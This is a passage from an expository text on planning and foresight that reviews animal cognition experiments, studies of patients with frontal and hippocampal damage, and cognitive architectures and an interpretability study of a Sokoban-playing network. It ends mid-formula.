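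Mulcahy and Call ran a control to rule this out. They gave apes grapes for returning with the right tool but didn't let them use it, and these apes did worse than those in the original experiment. But Suddendorf and Corballis point out that the four apes in the control were new to the experiment. Two of them never brought the tool back, so they never discovered that doing so earned grapes. The other two did as well as two of the apes in the original experiment.

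Kabadayi and Osvath's 2017 study of five ravens faced the same objection. The birds learned that a particular stone opened a box of food, and that a person would exchange a particular token for food. Later, before the box or the person was available, they picked the stone or the token from a set of useless objects, and they usually used it when they got the chance. Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf replied that training had already taught the ravens which objects led to food. In 2018, Johan Lind simulated both the ape and the raven experiments, using a learning model in which objects gain value from the rewards that follow them. The simulated animals reproduced the main patterns without any forward search. Apes and ravens may still be able to plan, but these experiments could produce much the same results if they couldn't.

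A better test makes the value of an object depend on which problem is coming. Boeckle and colleagues did this with New Caledonian crows in 2020. The researchers disagreed about animal planning but agreed on the study's design. A crow saw one of two devices, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. The objects included a tool that had worked on the other device and a small piece of food. The crows tended to choose the tool that fitted the device they had just seen. Stored value alone can't explain this, because both tools had earned rewards. A crow could still have learned a rule for each device, such as "after the tube, take the stick", but it would have had to remember that information across the delay.

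Wild chimpanzees have less opportunity to learn such rules. Those in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast leave their nests earlier when they are going to eat figs at a distant tree. They could have learned when to leave for each tree, but *What animals do not do or fail to find* argues that they had little chance to. Feeding empties a fig tree after 1.9 visits on average, and the chimpanzees sleep in a different place 98% of the time, so few journeys repeat. Flexible route planning is a more natural explanation, though without experiments we can't tell how much of the journey they consider before they set off.

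### Acting on a need that isn't there yet

Suddendorf and Corballis defend the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, that other animals can't act on a future need that differs from their present one. An ape that saves a tool for getting grapes probably wants grapes already, so it isn't a clear counterexample. Refuting the hypothesis would require an animal that has drunk its fill to arrange a drink for when it will be thirsty.

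Scrub-jays, which store food and come back for it later, provide some of the best evidence against this hypothesis. Raby and colleagues (2007) confined jays on alternate mornings in two rooms, one with breakfast and one without. When the birds unexpectedly got food to store in the evening, they put more of it in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, each room served a different food, and the jays tended to store in each room the food it lacked. This makes it less likely that they simply stored food wherever they had been hungry. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) also cites work showing that corvids (the crow family) store food according to what they will want later, even when this conflicts with what they want now.

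Jays also remember a lot about what they have stored. In a classic experiment summarised in *Time in mind*, birds that had learned that worms rot looked for worms first after a short delay and for peanuts first after a long one. Another group, whose old worms the experimenters always replaced with fresh ones, kept looking for worms. About six of the eight birds in each group followed the expected pattern.

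Suddendorf and Corballis aren't persuaded by this kind of evidence, because jays evolved to store food. Young jays hide all sorts of objects well before they start retrieving any. Rats keep storing food in places where it repeatedly spoils or disappears, although they avoid those places when they look for food. An inherited tendency, tuned by experience, might therefore produce behaviour that looks like foresight in this one area. The jays' choices are too specific for a fixed instinct to explain, but nobody has shown that jays can prepare for the next day in situations that don't involve storing food.

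Santino, a male chimpanzee at a Swedish zoo, gathered stones before visitors arrived and later threw them at people during aggressive displays. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* reports that he later also hid stones close to where visitors would stand. Nobody had trained him, and he was calm when he gathered the stones, so this looks like preparation for a future state of mind. But he was one animal with years of experience throwing stones at visitors, and nobody ran the controls that would rule out a habit built up by the visitors' reactions.

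Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, reviewed spoon tests of apes and preschoolers and concluded that some great apes pass if we apply the same criteria to both. Children start to pass tests of this kind at three or four. *Foresight beyond the very next event* reports that children who can accurately say what they did yesterday are also better at saying what they will do tomorrow, which fits the idea that both abilities draw on one system. Even adults aren't very good at setting aside their present needs, for example when they shop for food while hungry.

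### Catching a marble from a forked tube

In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published a test with two possible outcomes, unlike tool-saving tasks, which have one expected outcome. An experimenter drops a reward into an upside-down Y-shaped tube, and it comes out of either branch. To be sure of catching it, the subject has to put a hand under each exit.

The test needs hardly any language. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes* points out that using the second hand takes almost no effort and that both outcomes are equally likely, so children have no good reason to ignore one of them. Children of two and a half almost always cover only one exit and miss about half the time, according to *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*. From about age four, children cover both exits from the start and keep doing so, while three-year-olds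 fall in between.

The 2016 study and two follow-ups tested five chimpanzees, five orangutans and four monkeys. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, report that three of the chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits at some point without having seen anyone do it. All five then went back to using one hand. This is odd even if they understood nothing about possibilities, because using two hands succeeds twice as often. An animal learning purely by trial and error should have come to prefer it, given enough trials. Perhaps the apes had too few trials, or found the posture awkward.

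The usual explanation for the younger children's failure is that they have a "minimal representation" of possibility. They predict one outcome and treat it as a fact. In a related task, one coin was in a single chest and another was in one of a pair of chests. When a three-year-old had to throw a chest away, he explained that one coin was in the single chest and the other was in a particular chest of the pair, though he couldn't have known which of the two held it.

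Covering both exits doesn't prove that a child understands the alternatives. Redshaw and Suddendorf accept that a child might simply match a hand to each hole, or might think "maybe left" and "maybe right" without realising that each outcome excludes the other. A task with four cups can test whether a child realises this. An experimenter hides one sticker under cup A or B, and another under C or D. If A is empty, B must have a sticker, while C and D each have a 50% chance. If A has a sticker, B must be empty, so the best choice is C or D. A child who treats the cups as independent has no reason to avoid B. According to *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task in great apes*, children don't reliably switch to the other pair until they are five. Four baboons that passed the preliminary tests did better than chance, as a group, when the first cup was empty.

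### Possible events and possible actions

To pass the forked-tube test, a subject has to realise that the reward could come out on either side and think of an action that covers both. It could fail simply because it never thinks of using two hands. Seed and Dickerson's *Future thinking* describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which a toy mouse ran down a forked slide and children put out mats to catch it. Most three- to five-year-olds put out only one mat, yet they could say where the mouse would have ended up if it had gone the other way.

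Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024), in *Three-year-olds' ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities*, tested this explanation by showing children the possible actions first. In their second experiment, 48 children aged three or four watched videos of two adults catching a marble. One adult covered both exits and the other covered only one. Both caught it every time, so the children couldn't simply copy whoever succeeded. Another 48 children saw no videos. Three-year-olds who watched the videos did about as well as four-year-olds who watched them. In the other two experiments, the children only had to pick which adult would catch the marble "for sure", and the two age groups again did similarly. Many three-year-olds therefore seem able to recognise the better plan before they can come up with it. They may struggle mainly with generating options, and much less with choosing between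 them.

Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, took a similar approach with 15 chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee had two pieces of food on separate platforms that could tip. A person dropped a stone through a tube above the platforms. If the stone hit a platform that the chimpanzee wasn't holding steady, the food on it rolled away to the person. The tube was either straight, with an exit above one platform, or forked, with an exit above each. The chimpanzees had already practised holding both platforms.

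| | Straight tube | Forked tube |
|---|---|---|
| Held both platforms | 49% of trials | 73% of trials |
| Kept both pieces of food when holding only one platform | 86% | 47% |

The bottom row shows that when the chimpanzees held only one platform under the straight tube, it was usually the right one. Under the forked tube, they could only guess. They weren't more likely to hold both platforms after losing food on the previous trial, which counts against simple learning from mistakes during the test.

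Redshaw and Suddendorf object that the chimpanzees held both platforms under the straight tube about half the time, even though this was pointless. They found almost no difference on the first trial, when 7 of 16 animals held both platforms under the straight tube and 8 of 16 did so under the forked one (their count has one more animal than the original paper). They also note that there were two rewards, so a chimpanzee might have wanted to keep both pieces and noticed both more often when there was an exit above each. It wouldn't have to understand that the stone could hit only one of them.

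In their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) concede that the second exit could have drawn attention to the second platform. They point to an earlier study in which chimpanzees searched two boxes for food and stopped once they had found it, as if they knew there was only one reward. But they also report that chimpanzees failed a task in which one cup certainly contained food and another only might. They suggest that thinking about what one could do may be easier than thinking about what could happen.

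In a 2018 study by Lambert and Osvath, chimpanzees covered two exits on 24.4% of trials when two rewards were certain to fall, but on only 3.4% when one reward could fall from either exit. They were able to cover two exits in both cases, so uncertainty itself seems to have made the task harder, and physical awkwardness does not fully explain the apes' earlier failures.

More recent work weakens the case that chimpanzees can't prepare for both outcomes. In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually-exclusive possibilities and collective context strengthens this behavior*, Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues tested 21 chimpanzees with a U-shaped tube. The animals had practised catching food with one hand under a straight tube, but nobody had taught them to use two. Over half covered both ends by themselves, although the researchers had expected individuals to fail and pairs to succeed by taking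 one end each. The chimpanzees did this more when they had a partner, perhaps because of competition. Each trial had only one reward, so Redshaw and Suddendorf's point about wanting two rewards doesn't apply, though an animal could still have matched a hand to each hole.

Elephants mostly failed. Hope and colleagues tested 12 Asian elephants, which can cover both exits by putting the tip of the trunk in one and curving the rest of it under the other. Eight did so at least once, but only Nammei, a 16-year-old female, did it with any consistency, and she started after 205 trials. From then on she covered both exits on 46% of the trials she did alone. If that had always caught the food, and she had guessed on the rest, she would have succeeded on about 73% of trials:

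$$0.46\times1+0.54\times0.5=0.73$$

In fact, Nammei got the food on 61.5% of those trials, probably because food was harder to catch in the curve of her trunk. Covering both exits is therefore less clearly the best choice for an elephant than for a child, and the failures are harder to interpret. Her slow start does suggest that she learned the method from experience rather than by working out in advance what could happen.

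The forked-tube test requires more than selecting an action does, because the animal must prepare for two possible events it doesn't control, not just have two actions available. Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that even the rats whose place cells seem to represent the left arm of a maze and then the right may not understand that the two are mutually exclusive.

### Insects that take their time

Waddell and Park (2025), in *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain*, propose treating deliberation as a basic process that insects share with mammals, and measuring it by the time between sensing something and acting. Fruit flies take longer to tell two concentrations of an odour apart when the concentrations are closer together. Before a fly lays an egg, activity in certain neurons builds up over minutes towards a threshold, at a rate that depends on how good the site is compared with others. Honeybees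 sometimes opt out of difficult discriminations.

These delays are good evidence against a simple reflex, but an animal can choose slowly without imagining outcomes. If evidence builds up at a rate proportional to the difference $d$ between two options, and the animal acts when the total reaches a threshold $\theta$, the decision takes a time proportional to $\theta/d$, so halving the difference doubles the time. Scales with a lot of friction would also settle more slowly when the weights were nearly equal.

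Egg-laying experiments show more clearly what flies compare. Vijayan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An internal expectation guides Drosophila egg-laying decisions*, put single flies in dark chambers with patches of jelly containing different amounts of sugar. Flies prefer to lay on less sugary patches, which resemble rotting fruit. They readily laid eggs on a patch with a medium amount of sugar if the alternative was very sugary, but avoided the same patch if the alternative had no sugar. They couldn't see or smell the sugar from a distance, so their choice must have depended on the patches they had already visited.

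A fly could manage this by laying eggs whenever the sugar level drops. To test this, the researchers built a chamber with the sugariest patch in the middle, the sugar-free one on one side and the medium one on the other. A fly that walked from the sugar-free patch across the middle to the medium one experienced a drop in sugar as it left the middle. But flies that had visited the sugar-free patch in the last 30 seconds or so laid almost no eggs on the medium one.

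This suggests that a fly compares its current patch with an expectation based on recent visits. To see how that could work, give the patches made-up values of 1 (no sugar), 0.6 (medium) and 0.2 (very sugary). Let the expectation match a patch after a long stay, but move only a tenth of the way towards its value during a short one. When the fly arrives at the medium patch:

| Where it has been | Expectation | Medium patch minus expectation | What flies do |
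|---|---|---|---|
| A long time on very sugary | 0.2 | +0.4 | Lay |
| A long time on sugar-free | 1 | −0.4 | Hold back |
| Sugar-free, then briefly very sugary | 0.92 | −0.32 | Hold back |

As the fly stays on the medium patch, its expectation falls towards 0.6 and the patch starts to look acceptable. Real flies also became more willing to lay eggs there as time passed. Flies that had spent a long time on a worse patch laid unusually quickly when they reached a good one.

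So a fly can lay most of its eggs in the best available place without considering two places at once. At each moment it decides only whether to lay an egg here, which is the kind of decision Tomasello assigns to goal-directed agents. If an animal judges each option against its memory of recent quality, a series of yes-or-no decisions can produce many of the same choices as comparing the options directly. This makes it harder to infer an executive tier from good choices in mammals as well.

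### Which parts of selection other animals share

Weighing one thing against another is very common among animals. Even flatworms approach food that lies under an unpleasant light, and Bennett reports that they stop further away the brighter the light is. As with *C. elegans*, inherited wiring may be enough for this. The egg-laying experiments don't show much about goals either, because the flies' preference for low sugar stayed the same throughout.

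Acting for a future need is harder to establish than the goal-directed action that rats show in devaluation tests. The best evidence for it outside humans comes from jays, and the crow study makes it hard to explain corvids' apparent planning as a simple attraction to useful objects. Birds and mammals diverged over 300 million years ago, and birds lack the layered cortex of mammals. If corvids do plan, planning doesn't require a brain organised like a human's.

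Chimpanzees can prepare for two possible outcomes in some situations. Researchers have not yet shown that chimpanzees understand why they need to prepare for both, or that they can do so across many kinds of problem, as children can by about age five.

On present evidence, human foresight is distinctive mostly in what people do with imagined futures. They nest one scenario inside another, rehearse for a particular event such as a job interview, tell each other their plans and hold each other to them. Suddendorf and Corballis knew of no animal that deliberately practises for a specific event it expects. Some of this gap may arise because creatures that can talk are easier to study. But a rat can pass a devaluation test without any of these abilities.

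## People with damage to the frontal lobes or hippocampus

People can imagine next week and keep a plan going until it arrives, but they may not use these abilities every time they choose. Brain injuries help researchers find out whether they do, because an injury can destroy one ability and leave many others intact. Some people with damage to the frontal lobes remember what they are supposed to do but don't do it. Many people with damage to the hippocampus can't picture a scene that isn't in front of them. Both groups can still make some kinds of choice.

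### How a goal keeps control of behaviour

Acting on a goal is hardest when it conflicts with a habit. In the Stroop task, people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as GREEN in red ink. The right answer is "red", but people have had so much practice at reading that "green" comes to mind first. People with frontal damage find this difficult, especially if the instructions keep changing.

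Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, propose an explanation of how the brain selects actions for a goal. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes, holds a pattern of activity that represents the goal. While the pattern lasts, it gives extra input to the pathways outside the prefrontal cortex that serve the goal. Miller and Cohen compare these pathways to railway tracks, with the prefrontal cortex setting the switches.

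The formula for the worm's competing neurons can illustrate this. Suppose reading the word has an input of 1, naming the ink has an input of 0.6, and each loses half of the other's activity. The goal of naming the ink adds to the second input:

| Extra input from the goal | Activity for "red" (ink) | Activity for "green" (word) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.93 | "green" |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | "green" |
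| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.40 | "red" |

In the last row, the goal overrides the word by strengthening its rival, without suppressing the word directly. Miller and Cohen therefore treat attention and inhibition as two effects of one process. In the middle row, the goal is still active but too weak to override the word, so someone in that state could know the rule and still say "green".

Practice strengthens a pathway until it no longer needs this help. A visitor to England has to keep in mind that traffic comes from the right, and will probably look left again if they stop thinking about it. After enough crossings, looking right becomes automatic. Frontal damage should therefore disrupt new tasks more than familiar ones, and the evidence Miller and Cohen review fits this. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, patients learn to sort cards by one feature, such as colour, but can't adapt when the rule changes.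 Another patient, making coffee, did each step correctly but stirred before adding the cream.

A goal has to withstand distractions but still be open to change. Someone walking to work who spots a $20 bill should pick it up and then carry on. That means changing the immediate goal while keeping the one above it, as a chess player changes the next move but sticks to a strategy. In Hills's example, someone making coffee has to do the same when they go out for milk. Miller and Cohen suggest that the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia manage these subgoals together, but they leave open how.

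Sustained activity also can't explain how someone can decide at breakfast to buy groceries on the way home and later remember to do it. Miller and Cohen think it unlikely that the prefrontal cortex keeps this plan active all day. They suggest that the hippocampus stores a link between the plan and the journey home, so that starting the journey reactivates the plan. If so, people keep many goals by recalling them at the right time.

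### Objects that trigger actions

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte defined *utilisation behaviour*, in which people feel compelled to use whatever objects are in front of them. For instance, they may comb their hair for no apparent reason if there is a comb on the table. The review *Utilization Behavior* reports that these patients notice no mismatch between their actions and their intentions, and say they wanted to do what they did. Many also imitate other people.

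The patients recognise objects and know how to use them, but they seem to lack a goal strong enough to compete with the action an object prompts. There are other possible explanations, and researchers still disagree about the condition's causes and which brain areas it involves. The patients' own accounts don't settle the matter, because people might say they wanted to do something just because they find themselves doing it. In Wu's thought experiment, someone whose intention had vanished could no longer say what their movement was for. The behaviour of Lhermitte's patients suggests that such a person might give a reason anyway.

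Another case shows a clearer gap between knowledge and action. In *The central executive component of working memory*, Duncan and Baddeley recall a patient who was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. The patient started cutting at once and, when told this was a mistake, kept cutting while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

### Knowing a rule without following it

Such incidents are hard to study because they are unpredictable. Duncan and Baddeley describe a task that produces them more reliably. Thirteen pairs of letters or numbers flash up side by side, at 0.4 seconds per pair. The person must read out the letters on one side and ignore the numbers. A message at the start says which side to watch. After the tenth pair, a plus sign means "watch the right from now on" and a minus sign means "watch the left".

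Of 90 healthy adults, 15 ignored the plus and minus signs throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of these stayed on the side where they had started. They still remembered the rule, since all 90 people repeated it correctly when asked after those trials. The task wasn't too fast for them either. Once the experimenters drew more attention to the rule, 7 of the 15 soon began to follow it. In a later group of 41 people in their sixties, everyone who had failed eventually succeeded after the experimenter pointed out their mistakes.

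These people followed the message at the start of each trial, so a different message would have changed what they read out, but a different sign after the tenth pair would not have. Within a few seconds, the same person selected actions for one goal and failed to do so for another that they could describe equally well.

Duncan and Baddeley also tested seven people with head injuries that mainly affected the frontal lobes, and five of them ignored the signs. If frontal damage made no difference, seven people drawn at random from the patients and the 90 adults would include five or more who ignored the signs only about 0.4% of the time. However, they describe checking that the healthy adults remembered the rule but don't describe checking the patients, so some patients may have forgotten it.

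Healthy adults also show this failure. Almost all of those who scored very low on the Culture Fair test, which consists of unfamiliar visual puzzles, showed it, and none of those who scored very high did, though few people scored at either extreme. The seven patients had an average IQ of 89 on this test, 11 points below a comparison group of similar people.

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call it *goal neglect* when someone disregards a requirement they have understood and remembered. They found it extremely common after frontal damage. In healthy people it is more likely when a task is new, when there is little feedback about mistakes and when there are several requirements at once.

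One explanation is that complicated instructions overload people. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* describes a later version of Duncan's theory, in which people turn instructions into a "task model" with limited room, so some complicated instructions drop out or get too little weight. This fits an experiment in which 38 adults did the letter task and also pressed a key whenever a dot appeared. In the first 12 trials, people who had heard about the dots first missed an average of 3.2 of the early dots, compared with 6.6 for people who had heard about them last, although the dots were equally easy to see in both cases.

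*Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* also raises the possibility that the processes that choose a goal have poor access to what the outcomes are worth. This could explain why some people with damage to the lower and middle parts of the prefrontal cortex can state moral principles accurately and then break them. It explains the missed dots less naturally, because changing the order of the instructions didn't change what responding was worth. The two kinds of patient may have different problems.

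### Running errands

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three people whose head injuries had affected prefrontal areas. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function. But all three had severe difficulty with two tests that required them to do several fairly simple jobs over 15 to 30 minutes.

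In one of these, the Six Elements Test, people have 15 minutes to do some of each of six jobs. Nobody tells them when to switch, and nothing in the current job reminds them of the others. In the other, the Multiple Errands Test, people go out shopping with a list of errands and some rules. The three patients typically spent too long on individual jobs. Shallice and Burgess could rule out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients couldn't reactivate an earlier intention when nothing around them signalled it. The current job, which should have been a subgoal, had displaced the goal of getting through them all.

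Ordinary tests can miss this problem because the examiner keeps supplying the next goal. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* notes that these tests rarely leave people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes. A high IQ score can also mislead, because whether someone's intelligence seems normal after a frontal injury may depend on which test they took. Duncan and Baddeley tested three people with major frontal damage who scored between 126 and 130 on the WAIS, a standard IQ test that averages many different subtests. The same people scored 87, 99 and 109 on the Culture Fair test.

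Such problems can leave people dependent on others even when their general intellect is unimpaired, according to *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect*. The paper gives the example of cooking a meal, in which several things need attention at different times.

These patients still have options and can carry out each errand. They can also say what they set out to do, but the goal doesn't reliably control when they stop one errand and start another. Hunger prompts a rat at the levers, but nothing in a person's body signals that it is time to leave the bakery and go to the post office. Goal maintenance therefore matters much more for some choices than for others, and a creature that acts only on present needs may hardly require it.

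### Imagining a scene after hippocampal damage

After a motorcycle accident, a patient known as K.C. could no longer recall any specific event from his life. According to *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022), he kept his general knowledge of the world and of himself. But when he tried to imagine what he might be doing in the future, he described his mind as blank. Tulving took this as evidence that people need to be able to remember past episodes to imagine future ones.

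In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested this kind of imagination more systematically. They asked five people with amnesia and damage to both hippocampi, and ten similar people without brain damage, to imagine ten situations and describe them in detail. Seven were everyday or familiar scenes, such as a beach, a pub or a museum. The other three were events that might really happen to them, such as meeting a friend.

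| Average score | Patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.54 | 45.06 |
| Describing where things were | 2.38 | 5.28 |
| How well the scene held together in space | 0.10 | 3.68 |
| Own rating of how much they felt present (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 3.65 |

The patients could name things that belong on a beach, but they tended to imagine separate fragments rather than one place. Hassabis and colleagues tested whether the problem was a lack of details by giving one patient relevant pictures, sounds and smells, but he did no better. The researchers concluded that the hippocampus provides the spatial setting that holds a scene together. A rival theory is that people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences, in which case memory loss itself would be the main obstacle.

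One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia, which is evidence that memory can be impaired without impairing imagination. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that he had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, and what remained of the right one became more active when he imagined a scene. His case therefore shows that people with hippocampal damage can have quite different abilities, but not that people can imagine scenes without a hippocampus.

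### Money now or money later

If people had to picture the future in order to care about it, patients like K.C. should take whatever they can get now. Psychologists measure this by offering a choice between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. A common formula for the present value of a reward $A$ after a delay of $D$ days is

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where $k$ measures how steeply the person discounts the future. Suppose the choice is between $50 today and $100 in 30 days. With $k=0.02$, the later reward is worth $100/1.6=62.5$ dollars today, so the person waits. With $k=0.1$, it is worth only $25 and the person takes the $50.

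In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues report that people with amnesia, even K.C., do not discount future rewards unusually steeply. They infer that people can value future rewards without imagining future episodes, and without an intact hippocampus and surrounding areas.

People with amnesia may also make the same odd choices about risk as everyone else. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose the same amount both times. One explanation is that people imagine how much they would regret giving up a sure gain. In *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, Craver, Cova and colleagues argue against this explanation with evidence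 that people who can't imagine their personal futures also make these choices.

Imagining the future can still change a choice. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reviews studies in which healthy young adults became more willing to wait after prompts to imagine future events. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes an experiment in which healthy people became more patient when they imagined how they would spend the money, but people with hippocampal amnesia did not. Without the prompt, the two groups chose similarly. Imagining the future therefore seems to influence these decisions but not to be necessary for them.

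Some evidence suggests that people do need to imagine the future to choose normally. The editorial *Exploring future thinking processes in intertemporal choice and delay discounting* (2026) summarises a review by Dubois and colleagues of people with Alzheimer's disease, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. In all three conditions, people imagine the future in less detail and discount it more steeply. But these conditions also disrupt other parts of the brain, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which could make people impatient whether or not they can imagine the future. K.C. and similar patients are better evidence about whether imagining the future is necessary, because they can't do it and still choose normally.

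### Planning two steps ahead

A choice between $50 now and $100 later comes with all the information needed to make it. The two-step task is harder because players have to learn where each first choice usually leads. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019) gave a version of this task to 19 people who had had surgery for epilepsy and 19 similar people who had not. Surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe, including on average more than half of the hippocampus on that side.

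In each of 200 trials, players chose a spaceship that flew to one of two planets, where an alien might give them a reward. The comparison group mixed model-based and model-free choice fairly evenly, while the patients relied less on the model and more on whether their last choice had earned a reward. The patients still won about as much as the comparison group, but only because luck matters so much in this task that a better strategy barely affects the score.

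The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, but two other results make it more convincing. Among people with surgery on the right side, those who had lost more of the hippocampus made less use of a model, even after Vikbladh and colleagues controlled for the overall size of the damage. In rats, temporarily silencing the hippocampus also reduced model-based choice on a similar task.

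Vikbladh and colleagues are cautious about blaming the hippocampus alone. The surgery also removed nearby areas such as the amygdala, and years of epilepsy could have affected the rest of the brain. The story about planets may also have encouraged people to treat the task as a spatial one. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), a brain-scanning study of people with alcohol use disorder, gives some support to the last possibility. It found its strongest model-based signals in the hippocampus in a game about planets, whereas earlier studies that used abstract shapes and no story had not found clear signals there.

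In the same study, people with stronger model-based signals in the hippocampus were better at carrying out their intention to drink less. Miller and Cohen thought this kind of goal might need the hippocampus, because nobody can keep it continuously in mind for weeks. But brain scans can't show that the hippocampal activity helped people stick to their intention.

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, also affects planning. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), 30 people with this damage played Four-in-a-Row, a board game in which players try to line up four pieces. They overlooked relevant information and didn't search as far ahead as people without such damage. They did about as well as the other groups on the two-step task, but even the healthy players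 showed no sign of using a model there, so the task couldn't show whether the damage had impaired simpler planning.

### Why some choices survive

These results look inconsistent if "thinking about the future" is a single ability, but the tasks require different kinds of information:

| Task | What the chooser needs to know | Effect of hippocampal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Two levers after a meal (rats) | Which lever gives which food, and which food is still worth having | None detected |
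| Money now or later | The amounts and the delay, which are in the question | Discounting stays normal |
| Two-step task | Which choice usually leads where, and what has paid off lately | Less model-based choice |
| Describing an imagined beach | How a whole scene fits together in space | Severe in four of five patients |

A chooser can take consequences into account without picturing them. Someone who knows that $100 is more than $50, and that a month isn't very long, can decide to wait for the $100 without imagining what they will buy. The current-worth chooser at the fork works the same way.

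Results from the two-step task suggest that the hippocampus may also supply a map of what leads to what, which is more than bare facts but can be used without constructing a full scene. In Vikbladh and colleagues' comparison group, people who were better at remembering where objects were in relation to the edge of a virtual arena also made more use of a model when choosing spaceships. The link was weaker in the patients. Constructing a scene would be more useful for a new plan with many details that have to fit together in space, such as getting a sofa up an unfamiliar staircase. None of these experiments tested people on plans like that, so this part of the explanation is still a guess.

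Another difficulty is that most of these patients had decades of ordinary experience before their injuries. K.C. could have learned as a young man that waiting for a larger sum is worthwhile, and applied that general knowledge after his injury. His choices show that he didn't need to imagine the future when he made them, but he might never have become patient if he hadn't imagined it earlier in life.

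People whose hippocampus was damaged in early childhood would provide a better test if they had grown up unable to imagine scenes. But Mullally, Vargha-Khadem and Maguire (2014) report in *Scene construction in developmental amnesia* that these people can construct scenes, unlike most people injured as adults. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports that one of them, H.C., can also imagine future events. They may be using what is left of the hippocampus, or building scenes from general knowledge with other parts of the brain. Either way, they can't show whether someone who had never imagined the future would learn to plan for it.

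## Planning and goal pursuit in built systems

Every patient in these studies had a human brain, and most had years of ordinary experience before their injury. Engineers can build a system that has neither, record everything it is trained on, change one part and run it again. If such a system selects actions for a goal, then selection is possible without whatever the system lacks. But some designers have deliberately built in many features of human psychology, and their systems can't show that selection is possible without those features.

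### Architectures with goals built in

Soar is a cognitive architecture that runs as a computer program. It keeps a description of its current problem in working memory, proposes *operators* (possible next steps), and uses stored preferences to choose one. If the preferences don't settle the choice, for example because two operators are tied, Soar records the type of *impasse* and opens a smaller problem, called a *substate*, to resolve it. It then applies the answer to the original problem and saves it as a new rule. For example, a Soar program making coffee without milk might be tied between going to the shop and serving the coffee black. If it works out in a substate that the shop is shut, it can choose black coffee straight away the next time it has no milk and the shop is shut.

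Belief-desire-intention systems focus on maintaining goals. Their beliefs and desires generate options, and a filter turns some of these into intentions, which persist until a condition releases them. Designers can choose how persistent to make the system. A blindly committed delivery robot keeps going until it believes it has delivered the parcel. A single-minded one also stops if it concludes that delivery is impossible, and an open-minded one stops if nobody wants the parcel any more. Such rules keep a system from drifting away from its goal or replanning endlessly.

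Language agents are language models connected to software that lets them take actions, such as running code. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared them with ten older architectures, including these two. Many of the old mechanisms have modern counterparts. For example, some agents diagnose their own errors, and some turn a successful procedure into a reusable skill. But Fan and Lan found no agent that links the steps from impasse to saved rule as Soar does, and no general-purpose version of the full cycle of keeping, reconsidering and abandoning an intention. Their ratings are provisional and come from a single coder. If language agents still pursue goals well, that is some evidence that agents don't need these particular mechanisms.

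### A network that learned to plan

A system that nobody designed to plan is a stronger test. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied such a system in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

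Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019. Its designers used model-free training, in which it learned from rewards over 250 million moves, and gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. To give it time to compute, they had it run through its three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. In each layer, every square of the 8-by-8 board has its own 32 numbers, which the network updates at each tick and carries over to the next move.

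Networks like this play well and improve with extra computing time, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for plans, signs that it evaluated them by their consequences, and evidence that they affected its actions.

To find plans they used *linear probes*, very simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. If $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for a square and $w_k$ is the list of weights the probe has learned for answer $k$, then

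$$\text{score}_k=w_k\cdot g=\sum_{i=1}^{32}w_{k,i}\,g_i$$

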